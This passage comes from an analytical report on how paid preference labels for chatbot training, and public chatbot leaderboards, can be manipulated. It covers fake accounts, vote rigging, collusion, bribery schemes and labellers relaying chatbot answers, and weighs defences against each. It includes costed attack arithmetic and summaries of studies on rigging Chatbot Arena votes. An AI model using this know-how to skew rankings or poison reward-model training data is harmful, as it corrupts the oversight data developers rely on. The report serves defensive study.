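With 20 percent of the accounts, the attacker controls the majority on 5.8 percent of pairs, or about 580 of the 10,000. With 40 percent, the attacker controls the majority on 31.7 percent, or about 3,170. The attacker's real influence is greater, because one or two labels can decide the result for a pair on which the honest labellers are split. The last column of this table assumes that 70 percent of honest labels favour answer A and that the attacker always chooses B.

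| Attacker's share of accounts | Attacker supplies at least 3 of 5 labels | B wins the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 39% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 65% |

If there are 500 honest accounts, the attacker needs another 125 to hold 20 percent of the total, which cost $250 at $2 each. If every account does the same amount of work, the payer pays the attacker $400 for 10,000 labels. The attacker makes a $150 profit and more than doubles the number of pairs that B wins. Training on the individual labels instead of the majority vote doesn't avoid the problem, since A's expected share still falls from 70 to 56 percent.

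### Rigging public chatbot rankings

The best evidence on how far bulk voting can move a result comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Anyone can visit the site, compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the chatbots with the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't pay voters, but a high rank is valuable publicity for a chatbot's maker. Researchers have tested attacks on copies of the site's voting records, not on the live ranking.

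Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who could recognize one chatbot's answers 95 percent of the time and always voted for it. Raising the fifth-ranked chatbot by one place took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. A chatbot near the bottom, where there were fewer votes to outweigh, climbed four places with 381 votes. Because most comparisons didn't include the favoured chatbot, the attacker needed about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes.

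Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can raise their chatbot's rank even by voting in comparisons that don't include it. The formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two rivals can also change a third chatbot's score. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred extra votes could improve a chatbot's rank. With 20,000 votes, attackers who used every comparison gained about 10 places on average, while those who voted only when their chatbot appeared gained about 4. In the same way, an attacker's labels can change a reward model's scores for responses the attacker never labeled.

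In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could gain two or three places in a ranking based on about 100,000 votes by controlling under 2 percent of them. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so larger rankings are safer. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, and 2 percent of those would be more than 100,000.

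Attackers can manipulate a ranking with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised some chatbots by as many as 15 places by adding sincere votes on questions that suited those chatbots, such as questions in Hungarian. This is a problem for a payer who collects choices from users' own conversations, but not for one who chooses the pairs.

To compare defences, Huang and colleagues wrote the cost of an attack as

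$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where N is the number of comparisons, m is the number allowed per account, and the last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognize the chatbot, which they put at $440. Without any defences, this is nearly the whole cost. If the site allowed 100 comparisons per account and each account cost $2, the 206,000 comparisons would require 2,060 accounts and add $4,120. Refusing repeated prompts would be far more effective. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would cost the attacker about $2.20 per comparison, or roughly $450,000 in total, though it may fail against chatbots whose text carries a recognizable mark.

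Looking for suspicious voters worked less well. A statistical test caught attackers who voted at random on comparisons that didn't involve their chatbot, but missed those who voted in line with the public ranking. The site could catch these attackers too by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but that would mislead ordinary readers.

Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80 percent of the gain from one simple attack. A detector of unusual voting patterns caught only 20 percent of attackers once they mixed in some normal votes. Discarding votes that contradicted the chatbots' established win rates still left the best attacks with gains of six or seven places. If used on value labels, this last filter would also discard honest disagreement.

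Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to rig its ranking. It already had bot detection and limits on voting, and was adding logins.

### Voting rules that make extra votes useless

Another approach is to combine labels using a rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice. Researchers call such a rule false-name-proof. Majority voting isn't, because someone on the losing side of a 3–2 vote can win by adding two accounts.

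Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that treats the options alike, never makes anyone worse off for voting, and gives no one an advantage for voting more than once. With two options, the best of these rules picks an option if all the votes are for it and otherwise tosses a coin.

A voting rule that gives no advantage to extra accounts can do no better than toss a coin when labellers disagree. With one vote for each answer, a rule that treats the answers alike has to give each an even chance. A second vote for A might come from the same person, so it can't be allowed to raise A's chances. The same is true of every further vote, so the rule still tosses a coin at 100 votes to 1. If 70 percent of labellers prefer the same answer in each pair, five honest labellers will all agree on only about 17 percent of pairs, and the payer will have to settle the rest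 by chance.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, show how much changes when extra votes cost something. Everyone gets one free vote, and each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If A has at least as many votes as B and both have at least one, the best rule picks A with probability

$$P(A) = \min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right\}$$

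where the x's are the numbers of votes. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, which is what it costs, so nobody gains by casting one. With c at 0.15, A wins a 3–2 vote 65 percent of the time and a 4–1 vote 95 percent of the time. In a large election, the rule almost always picks the majority's choice, because it leaves the result to chance only when the margin is below 1/(2c).

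However, five labels can't produce a large margin. If an extra account costs 1 percent of what the attacker stands to gain, A wins a 4–1 vote only 53 percent of the time. The rule also fails if supporters share the cost of extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer give a version that works in that case, but when c is 0.15, it lowers A's chance of winning a 5–2 vote from 95 to 66 percent.

A more basic problem with paid labelling is that the payer rewards every vote. An account that costs $2 and supplies 80 labels earns $3.20, so the cost of an extra vote is negative and the rule can't deter anyone. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) describes a similar tension in blockchain governance, where designers make voting costly to discourage duplicate identities but also reward people for taking part. The payer has to make an extra account cost more than it earns before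 a voting rule can help.

### Phone numbers and identity documents

The cheapest common check is to text a code to a phone number. Most honest people already have a number, so this costs them almost nothing, but attackers can rent numbers from businesses that keep thousands of SIM cards. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), passing one check cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

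The 125 accounts in the earlier example would cost $12.50 at the British price instead of $250. Some purchased numbers fail, though. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. A payer could accept only numbers from expensive countries, but would then lose much of the worldwide crowd that made an open platform attractive. In countries that register SIM cards by name, a phone number can also identify the person behind a pseudonym.

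Asking for a scan of an identity document and a selfie is more intrusive and often not much more secure. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that criminals could buy a scan and matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway meal, and that camera-emulation tools were getting past live video checks. Criminals can also buy accounts that have already passed identity checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a TikTok account wholesaler that offers some accounts already verified under China's real-name rules.

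Each company that collects identity documents adds to the number that can be stolen. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a breach allegedly traced to the verification company IDScan.net. A labeller who hands over a passport to earn a few dollars takes on a risk that may last for years. If the scan is stolen, someone else may use it to open a false account with another payer.

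### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one unique human, ideally without revealing which one. The best-known scheme is World ID, from a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that a device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are unique before the project issues an ID. The person can then prove to a payer that they hold a valid ID without giving a name. The proof includes a code that stays the same for each pairing of person and payer, so the payer can detect a second registration.

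World ID spread to new uses in October 2026. It became generally available to Zoom's business customers, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks and for AI agents that act for a verified person. The app is now available in more than 150 countries, but proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). A labeller earning 4 cents a label is unlikely to travel far to visit one.

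The scan shows that a unique person registered, but not whether that person is the one using the account now. In 2023, CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* relayed reports that people in China were buying scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. According to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT has since argued that a black market in verified accounts weakens the project's original purpose. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million* reports that in April 2026 he exposed services selling verified accounts for as little as 50 cents. That price calls for caution because the accounts were described as "KYC-verified", which usually refers to document checks, so some may not have involved an iris scan.

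The following table shows how quickly a buyer could recover these prices at 4 cents a label.

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Labels to recover it | Time at 4 seconds a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| British phone check | $0.10 | 3 | 12 seconds |
| American phone check | $0.26 | 7 | 28 seconds |
| Verified World account, lowest 2026 price | $0.50 | 13 | 52 seconds |
| Japanese phone check | $4.93 | 124 | about 8 minutes |
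| Iris scan, lowest 2023 price | $30 | 750 | 50 minutes |

Iris scans still have an advantage over phone numbers because each one needs a living person who hasn't registered before. An attacker who wants 125 identities has to find 125 people willing to sell theirs. A payer could make renting identities harder by asking for a fresh face check before each session, so that the registered person has to be present, but that would also make labelling slower and less private for everyone else.

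World ID poses an unusual privacy risk because people can't change their irises after a leak. ZachXBT accused the project of targeting people in low-income countries with small token payments for their biometric data. Biometric Update reported that the network had reached 10 million verified people by January 2025, that regulators continued to block it in some places, and that Chile had acted against it for collecting minors' biometrics. A payer who required World ID would draw on a small and unusual part of the public.

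### Friends, deposits and a good record

Social-graph methods look for fake accounts using information about who knows or vouches for whom. One person can create thousands of fake accounts and link them to one another, but will usually find it harder to get links from real people. The fakes therefore tend to form a cluster with few connections to the rest of the network, and the payer can limit how many accounts it accepts from that cluster. This costs little money, but labellers have to reveal their social ties, and newcomers without friends on the platform can't get in. Attackers can also befriend real users or pay them for links. A religious minority or a group of recent migrants may also form a tight cluster with few outside links, and if the labels concern values, excluding that group would remove opinions the payer was missing.

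Deposits don't require personal information. In the earlier example, a random clicker made 40 cents from an account that the payer closed at the third failed check. A deposit of 50 cents, which the payer keeps when it closes the account, would turn that into a loss. But someone who wants to steer the result can read every pair, pass the attention checks on all 125 accounts, and eventually get every deposit back. An attacker who can afford a thousand times as much as a poor labeller can open a thousand times as many accounts, which is Douceur's resource problem again.

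A payer can also make labellers earn its trust by giving new accounts little work and offering better terms after, say, 200 good labels. Reading that many pairs takes a little over two hours. At $6 an hour that time is worth $13.33, but the labeller earns $8, so each trusted account costs an attacker about $5.33 on top of the price of opening it. The attacker loses that investment if the account is banned. But honest newcomers bear the same cost, and an account with a good record can be sold. The listings DomainTools found included Google advertising accounts with "high trust", priced from £5 to €300. A long record also makes a labeller less anonymous, because hundreds of answers about religion and family may be enough to identify someone.

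### Limits on what one account can earn

The simplest defence is a cap on pay. If each account can supply only 25 labels, it earns at most $1, so nobody would spend $2 to open one just for the money. The payer would need 2,000 accounts to collect all 50,000 labels. An attacker who wanted to control a fifth of them would spend $800 and earn back $400. The attacker would therefore lose $400 instead of making $150, but a company or campaign with a stake in how chatbots talk about families could easily afford that.

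The cap also depends on the price of an account. If an attacker can pass an American phone check for 26 cents, the payer has to cap each account at six labels to keep extra accounts unprofitable. The payer would then need more than 8,300 people, and six labels are far too few to show whether a given person is reading the answers.

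## Collusion, bribes and votes that settle bets

Even if every account belonged to a different person, those people could agree on their answers in advance. Identity checks can't catch this, because everyone involved is real.

### Answer keys and group chats

Mechanical Turk workers have long used outside forums to share well-paid tasks and warn one another about payers who reject good work. Most of this is harmless, and it gives isolated workers some protection. But people can also use a forum or a group chat to share answers.

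Gold questions are the easiest to share because payers reuse them. Suppose 500 people each judge 100 of the family-duties pairs, plus 20 gold questions from a stock of 200. Each ordinary pair goes to five people, while each gold question goes to about 50. If 50 labellers belong to one group chat, they will see a typical gold question five times between them, while most ordinary pairs won't reach any of them. They can identify the gold questions from the repeats, and after a few rejections they will also know the payer's answers. Replacing gold questions more often would help, but the payer's staff would have to write many more of them.

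The group can also steer the results on ordinary pairs. If labellers choose their own work, the 50 members can work in threes and decide the majority vote on 1,666 of the 10,000 pairs. If the payer assigns pairs at random, they will hold a majority on only about 86. Random assignment also limits copying, because a member will share a pair with another member only about a third of the time.

A payer that scores labellers against one another can also hide who it compares with whom. Suppose the payer uses the multi-task rule, which subtracts chance agreement, and the 50 members always pick the answer with more commas. They average 0.5 points when compared with one another and 0 when compared with outsiders. If they can't tell which comparison they are in, they average 0.05 points, while honest readers average 0.16.

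Hidden pairing doesn't stop copying. If one member reads a pair honestly and another copies the choice, the copier scores 0.18 on average against outsiders, the same as an honest reader, and 0.5 against the member who read the pair. Copying therefore pays better than reading, and it also saves time.

Random assignment and hidden pairing do not prevent the uninformative equilibria described earlier, such as everyone picking the longer answer. Labelers can reach these equilibria without communicating, because a habit they all share makes their answers agree regardless of how they are paired.

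### Telling collusion from agreement

A payer can detect possible collusion by checking the finished labels for people who made the same mistakes. If two people label 100 photographs independently and each gets 10 wrong, they should both be wrong on about one photograph. If they share eight mistakes, one has probably copied the other, unless those eight photographs were blurred.

Value labels have no mistakes to count, so a payer looking for collusion has to count departures from the majority. Suppose two devout labellers judge the same 100 pairs, 20 of which concern religious duty. Each goes against the majority on 90 percent of those 20 pairs and 10 percent of the other 80, which makes 26 departures. If their departures were independent, both would go against the majority on about 7 of the same pairs. Because they share a faith, they actually do so on about 17. Two cheats with the same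 rate of departure would produce the same overlap if they copied about half their answers from each other.

Random assignment makes this test harder to run. With 500 labellers doing 100 pairs each, any two share fewer than one pair on average. The payer could give everyone the same 100 pairs for $4 a person, but those pairs would be the easiest for a colluding group to put in an answer key.

The way people answer is better evidence. Copiers tend to answer soon after one another and much faster than anyone could read. The payer can also vary the order of the two answers between labellers, which defeats an answer key that only lists "first" or "second". Some weeks later, the payer can show a reworded version of the same pair. People who share a conviction should usually give the same answer again, while people who relied on a key will have to read the new version or guess.

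Some coordination is hard to condemn. A church might urge its members to sign up and answer according to their consciences, without any of them lying or copying. If the payer wants evidence of what the public thinks, these labellers distort the sample. But if the aim is to give labellers some authority over the chatbot, the church is only encouraging its members to take part, as a political party does before an election.

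### Paying jurors to agree

Some blockchain services treat agreement as the goal and pay people for it. Kleros, for example, settles disputes such as whether a freelancer delivered the agreed work. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Kleros* explains that anyone can join the pool of jurors without screening, but must put down a deposit. Kleros draws jurors from the pool at random, and the majority decides the case. Jurors who vote with the majority, which Kleros calls voting "coherently", earn fees, while those who don't can lose part of their deposits to those who do.

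The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) illustrates it with two people who have to meet in New York but can't communicate. Many would go to Times Square at noon, because it stands out and they expect the other person to think so too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Kleros's designers expect the truth to be the focal point of a dispute, so that jurors vote for it because they expect everyone else to.

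That is plausible when the question is whether a website works. On harder questions, jurors may settle on something else. In a critique that appears in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, Jinzhe Tan objects that the focal point may be the simplest answer rather than the just one. Kleros disputed some of his criticisms in a reply.

Coherence pay has the same fault as output agreement on questions of value, since it rewards guessing the popular answer. For example, suppose three jurors vote on which answer about the father is better, and each earns $1 for voting with the majority and loses $1 otherwise. One juror prefers B but thinks each of the other two has a 70 percent chance of choosing A. This juror would expect to be in the majority 91 percent of the time and earn 82 cents on average by voting A, compared with 51 percent and 2 cents by voting B.

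Kleros concedes in its design paper that it can't stop pseudonymous jurors from communicating, so they could collude, and it offers appeals as a partial answer. Jurors earn money by agreeing with the people who would decide a later appeal, and they can't make a deal with those people before they are drawn. In notes on the design, the blockchain engineering firm Nethermind favours making each new jury one more than twice the size of the last (3 jurors, then 7, then 15), so that the new jurors always outnumber the old ones.

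Larger juries are harder to corrupt, but they are also more likely to outvote honest dissenters. The juror who prefers B has a 51 percent chance of being in the majority on a jury of 3, 26 percent on a jury of 7 and 9 percent on a jury of 15. If the question has a true answer, this is a strength, because a larger jury of reasonably competent people is more likely to find it. But when people differ over values, a larger jury only makes the minority more likely to lose its money.

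Low pay could also attract people with ideological motives. One participant in *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, an online discussion of the design, suggested this would happen if fees were small compared with the risk of losing a deposit. It seems at least as likely when people are offered 4 cents for an opinion on family duties.

### A bribe that costs the briber nothing

Paying for agreement also makes bribery cheap. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small amount on top of it.

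Suppose jurors get $1 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber who wants the false answer X to win promises to pay $1.10 to everyone who votes for X, but only if X loses.

| | You vote for the truth | You vote for X |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | $1 | $1.10, from the briber |
| Most others vote for X | $0 | $1 |

Voting for X pays a juror better whatever the others do. If everyone therefore votes for X, X wins and the briber pays nothing, because the bribe is due only if X loses. Even a juror who is certain that the attack will fail does better by joining it, because the briber bears the cost of failure. Jurors have to believe the promise, but the briber can lock the money into a blockchain program that pays it out automatically.

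A briber would need little money to influence value labels. If the payer in the family-duties example gave 4 cents only to labellers who matched the majority, a briber could promise 4.4 cents for each losing vote for B. At most two of the five labels on a pair can lose, so $880 would be enough to cover all 10,000 pairs, and the briber would get all of it back if the plan worked.

One of several defences Buterin considers is to have a later round of voting decide who gets paid for the current round, and another round after that decide who gets paid for the later one. This would not necessarily force a briber to corrupt every future round. If people expect the briber to pay for one distant round, whatever the result, they have a reason to go along with the bribe in all the rounds before it.

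Large deposits are a simpler defence. Paul Sztorc, who designed the Truthcoin voting system, proposed taking more from the losing side the closer the vote is. If each juror has deposited $20 and a nearly even split costs the losers all of it, the briber has to promise them more than $21 instead of $1.10. The attack still works in theory, but only for someone who can convincingly promise a great deal of money. For value labels, though, this rule would perversely take the most from losing jurors on the questions where honest disagreement is greatest, because those votes are the closest.

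Jurors could also try to exploit the briber. If slightly more than half vote for the truth and the rest vote for X, the truth wins and those who voted for X collect the bribe. But if the bribe is large enough, each juror voting for the truth would earn more by switching to X, and once enough of them switch, X wins and the briber pays nothing.

Buterin stops short of calling such voting systems useless. He notes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because enough people act honestly that bribers can't be sure of success. His follow-up, Buterin (2015), *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, considers systems in which users judge for themselves which result to accept, so winning the vote isn't enough.

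### Why prediction markets can reward a dissenter

Prediction markets avoid this problem by waiting for an event and settling bets on its outcome. Suppose a share pays $1 if a bill passes and nothing if it fails, and the market price is 60 cents. A parliamentary aide who has good reason to put the chance at 90 percent can expect to make 30 cents on each share. The aide profits from knowing something other traders don't, and profits most when they are badly wrong, whereas under a majority vote the aide would lose money for the same knowledge.

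A prediction market on a bill works because traders' opinions can't change whether the bill passes. No such event will ever settle whether the father should have moved in. A payer could let people bet on the result of an opinion survey, much like the paid predictions described earlier, but the values would then come from the survey rather than the market.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to do without the event. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state their own probability that the answer to a question is yes. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the event. With r for the last forecast, qₜ for a participant's forecast and qₜ₋₁ for the one before it, the participant's pay is

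$$\text{pay}_t = r\,\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\,\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

Suppose the market stands at 50 percent and the last forecast turns out to be 80 percent. Someone who moved the market from 50 to 70 percent earns 0.17 points, while someone who moved it from 50 to 30 percent loses 0.34. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd that keeps giving the same number gets no reward, which is a clear advantage over paying people to match the majority.

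A participant might try to profit by misleading the person who makes the last forecast, who sees all the earlier ones. Hiding the earlier forecasts would prevent this, but people would then hedge towards whatever everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and his co-authors instead place enough people with information of their own between each scored participant and the last forecaster to make one person's influence negligible. Participants too close to the end get a flat fee and are not scored. If each person's private clue is right 70 percent of the time, the paper's formula requires six later participants. A payer who wanted an average of 20 scored participants per question would therefore need 26, or 260,000 forecasts for 10,000 pairs, compared with 50,000 labels in the original plan.

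The paper also considers running two isolated markets on the same question and scoring the people in one against those in the other. This resembles hidden pairing, and it would make collusion harder if the payer assigned people to the markets at random. The researchers prefer a single market because each of the two would collect only half the information.

Honest forecasting is provably an equilibrium, but the proof rests on strong assumptions. Participants must be fully rational, care only about their average earnings, and start from the same beliefs. Each must hold a private clue that shifts those beliefs at least a little without making them certain of the answer, and different clues must lead to different forecasts. Given the true answer, one person's clue must provide no further information about anyone else's.

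The last assumption only makes sense if a true answer exists. The researchers have in mind questions such as whether a policy caused some effect, which have an answer even if nobody can observe it. It is much less clear what would count as the true answer about the father. If it means what most people in the country would choose, a survey could find out. If it means what a son or daughter ought to do, people with different moral outlooks start from different beliefs, and someone who firmly believes in filial duty has little reason to treat other people's forecasts as clues.

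The market also combines all the forecasts into one number, which is a drawback for a payer who wants to know how opinion divides. The model leaves out the cost of effort. The researchers list adding that cost and testing the mechanism on people as future work. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, found no such truth-elicitation schemes in practical use. It attributes this partly to their complexity, their vulnerability to fake accounts, and the risk that voters all rely on the same source.

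### When token holders settled the bets

Even when a bet concerns a real event, somebody has to decide whether the event happened. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, uses UMA, a separate blockchain protocol, for many of these decisions. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it stands. A first challenge can restart the process with a new proposal, and if the disagreement continues, it can go to a vote by people who hold UMA's tokens.

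Votes are weighted by the number of tokens each voter has staked, and an answer wins with 65 percent of the weighted vote. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), voters submit hidden ballots and then reveal them, the process takes 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote incorrectly (in practice, against the winning side) lose some of their stake.

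Few proposals are disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1 percent. Many disputes are also routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54 percent ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one.

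The system's reputation suffered most from a few large cases. In March 2025, people traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes", although no agreement had been reached. ForkLog relayed a report that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all the votes, through three accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* instead names a single staker with about 1.3 million tokens, and adds that nobody involved seems to have made much money. It is therefore unclear whether this was a profitable fraud. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to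 refund them.

The other notorious ruling of 2025 was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit before July. Trading on the question had exceeded $200 million. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some people called a suit and others didn't. UMA's voters ruled "No". Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that traders complained of centralized control and subjective interpretation, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation.

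Traders had reason to worry about who was voting. *SoK* reports that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6 percent of the votes, and the 13 largest together could win any vote. Voting power may be even more concentrated, since one person can own several wallets. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

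UMA's main protection is that an attack should cost more than it earns, because a corrupt ruling would lower the value of the attacker's own tokens. Liu, Yang and colleagues examined about 3,000 disputed markets and found 24 in which the possible gain from a false ruling exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. UMA also has no independent check on a corrupt majority, because whatever the majority chooses counts as correct. Honest voters on the losing side could lose part of their stake.

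They propose keeping the vote but letting anyone who puts up a deposit send the result to a trusted reviewer, who can take the stakes of people who voted for a false outcome. They acknowledge that this works only if the question has one correct answer. For ambiguous markets such as the one about the suit, they say a penalty for the wrong answer is "not well-defined".

UMA and Polymarket have changed some of the rules. Nechepurenko describes a newer version of UMA's system that can restrict who may propose an outcome. This should reduce premature proposals, which caused more than half of the votes, but it doesn't spread voting power more widely. Market creators also issue clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549, most of them issued after the question had entered UMA's system but before anyone had proposed an outcome. Clarifying a vague question is better than leaving it vague, but it may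 change the terms for traders who have already placed bets.

The disputes continued through 2026. UMA ruled on 230 Polymarket contracts in April, up from 79 in an earlier month, according to the newsletter Briefs, which cites Bloomberg. In June, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran got stuck over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that nine of the anonymous token holders controlled half the voting power. A July lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of settling bets was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

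In October, Polymarket was testing a rebuilt system with modular oracles, which are interchangeable components for settling bets (Smith (2026), *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*). Disputes over rulings have continued, and one market went to final review in early December after traders challenged two proposed "Yes" outcomes (EconoTimes (2026), *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

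Language models might take over some of this work. Wen, Zhou and Huang gave five models web access and asked them to settle 259 disputes using only information available before each ruling. The best models, all from 2025, matched UMA's decision in 88 to 90 percent of cases. Most disputes therefore seem to have an interpretation that both people and models can find. But the study measured agreement with UMA, so a model that correctly rejected a bad ruling would have been marked wrong.

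### Using these lessons for value labels

The clearest lesson for buyers of value labels is not to weight votes by money. Token voting gave a few wallets control even over questions of plain fact. On questions about family duties, it would give the most influence to whoever could afford the largest stake. One label per person is the right goal, though it is much harder to enforce when labelers use pseudonyms.

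Secrecy is another defence that carries over to labelling, but the ballots need to stay secret after the vote closes. Hiding them only until then keeps people from following a large holder's early vote, but still lets a briber check the revealed ballots and pay accordingly. A payer who buys labels doesn't need to publish who chose what. Labellers could send a briber screenshots, but those are easy to fake, so the briber would have less reason to trust them. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the payer counted the labels honestly.

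Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Journalists were able to link UMA's voters to bets through the traces they leave on a public blockchain, but a labeller who works for a rival chatbot company or a campaign group leaves no such trace. A false ruling on Polymarket can pay out within days, while the gain from nudging a chatbot's views on family duties is diffuse and slow, which should deter people who want quick money more than those with a cause.

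The largest difference from training labels is that a bet needs a winner. UMA had to rule on whether Zelenskyy wore a suit because the money had to go to one side. A payer collecting labels can record that three labellers preferred answer A and two preferred answer B, and pay all five the same. Miller's bribe is then no longer free, because it works only when labellers' pay depends on joining the majority. The briber would have to actually pay for each label, though at 5 cents each, a fifth of the 50,000 labels would still cost only $500.

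## Language models answering for paid people

A labeller who is a real person with one account and no accomplices can still submit a chatbot's choice instead of their own. They paste the question about the father and both answers into the chatbot, ask which is better, and click on the one it picks. Proof of personhood can't detect this, because it shows only that a person registered, not who or what judged the answers.

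A worker may consult a chatbot on some answers, or hand the whole task to an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) write that it is fairly easy to have an agent fill in one survey from a link, but much harder to have agents hold accounts on a platform, find their own work and go unnoticed for months.

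Workers in the family-duties example would profit by delegating to AI agents. Even at 1 cent per label, which is more than Lambert's estimate, agents could produce all 50,000 labels for $500, and their owners would collect $2,000. An agent that spent 30 seconds on each pair would earn its owner $3.60 an hour from one account after costs. A careful reader earns the same amount, but the agent's owner could do something else during that hour.

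### How often workers consult a chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from workers' chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly. The researchers matched the messages by time to records of 712,930 submissions the workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer in the overlapping conversations.

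Workers had used ChatGPT to answer for them in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0 percent, and the share did not grow over the three years. About 68 percent of the workers had done this at least once, but 21 people, 5 percent of the group, accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate falls to 0.4 percent. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

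The kind of answer workers get from ChatGPT matters as much to a buyer of value labels as how often they use it. In 55 percent of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. In 53 percent, it supplied a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer, which takes only a click to enter.

The 1 percent may be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots and the researchers didn't have those histories. It may also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably turn to it during paid work more than other people do.

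Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting for AI use. Of those asked directly, 11 percent said they had used AI to help with a study. The rest reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, so nobody had to admit to any particular one. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and comparing their counts with those from lists without it gave an estimate of 14 percent. Both figures are lower than the chat histories suggest. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68 percent of those had used it on a study, that would be at least 43 percent of the sample. Many may have forgotten, or may not count one quick question as help.

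Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found much more suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In July and August 2025 they gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in another from elsewhere, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they suspected 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 percent of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

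An often-quoted estimate from 2023 put the share of Mechanical Turk workers using language models at 33 to 46 percent. It is now mainly of historical interest. It came from a single job, summarizing text, the kind of work people most readily give to a chatbot.

### What agents can do, and where they have turned up

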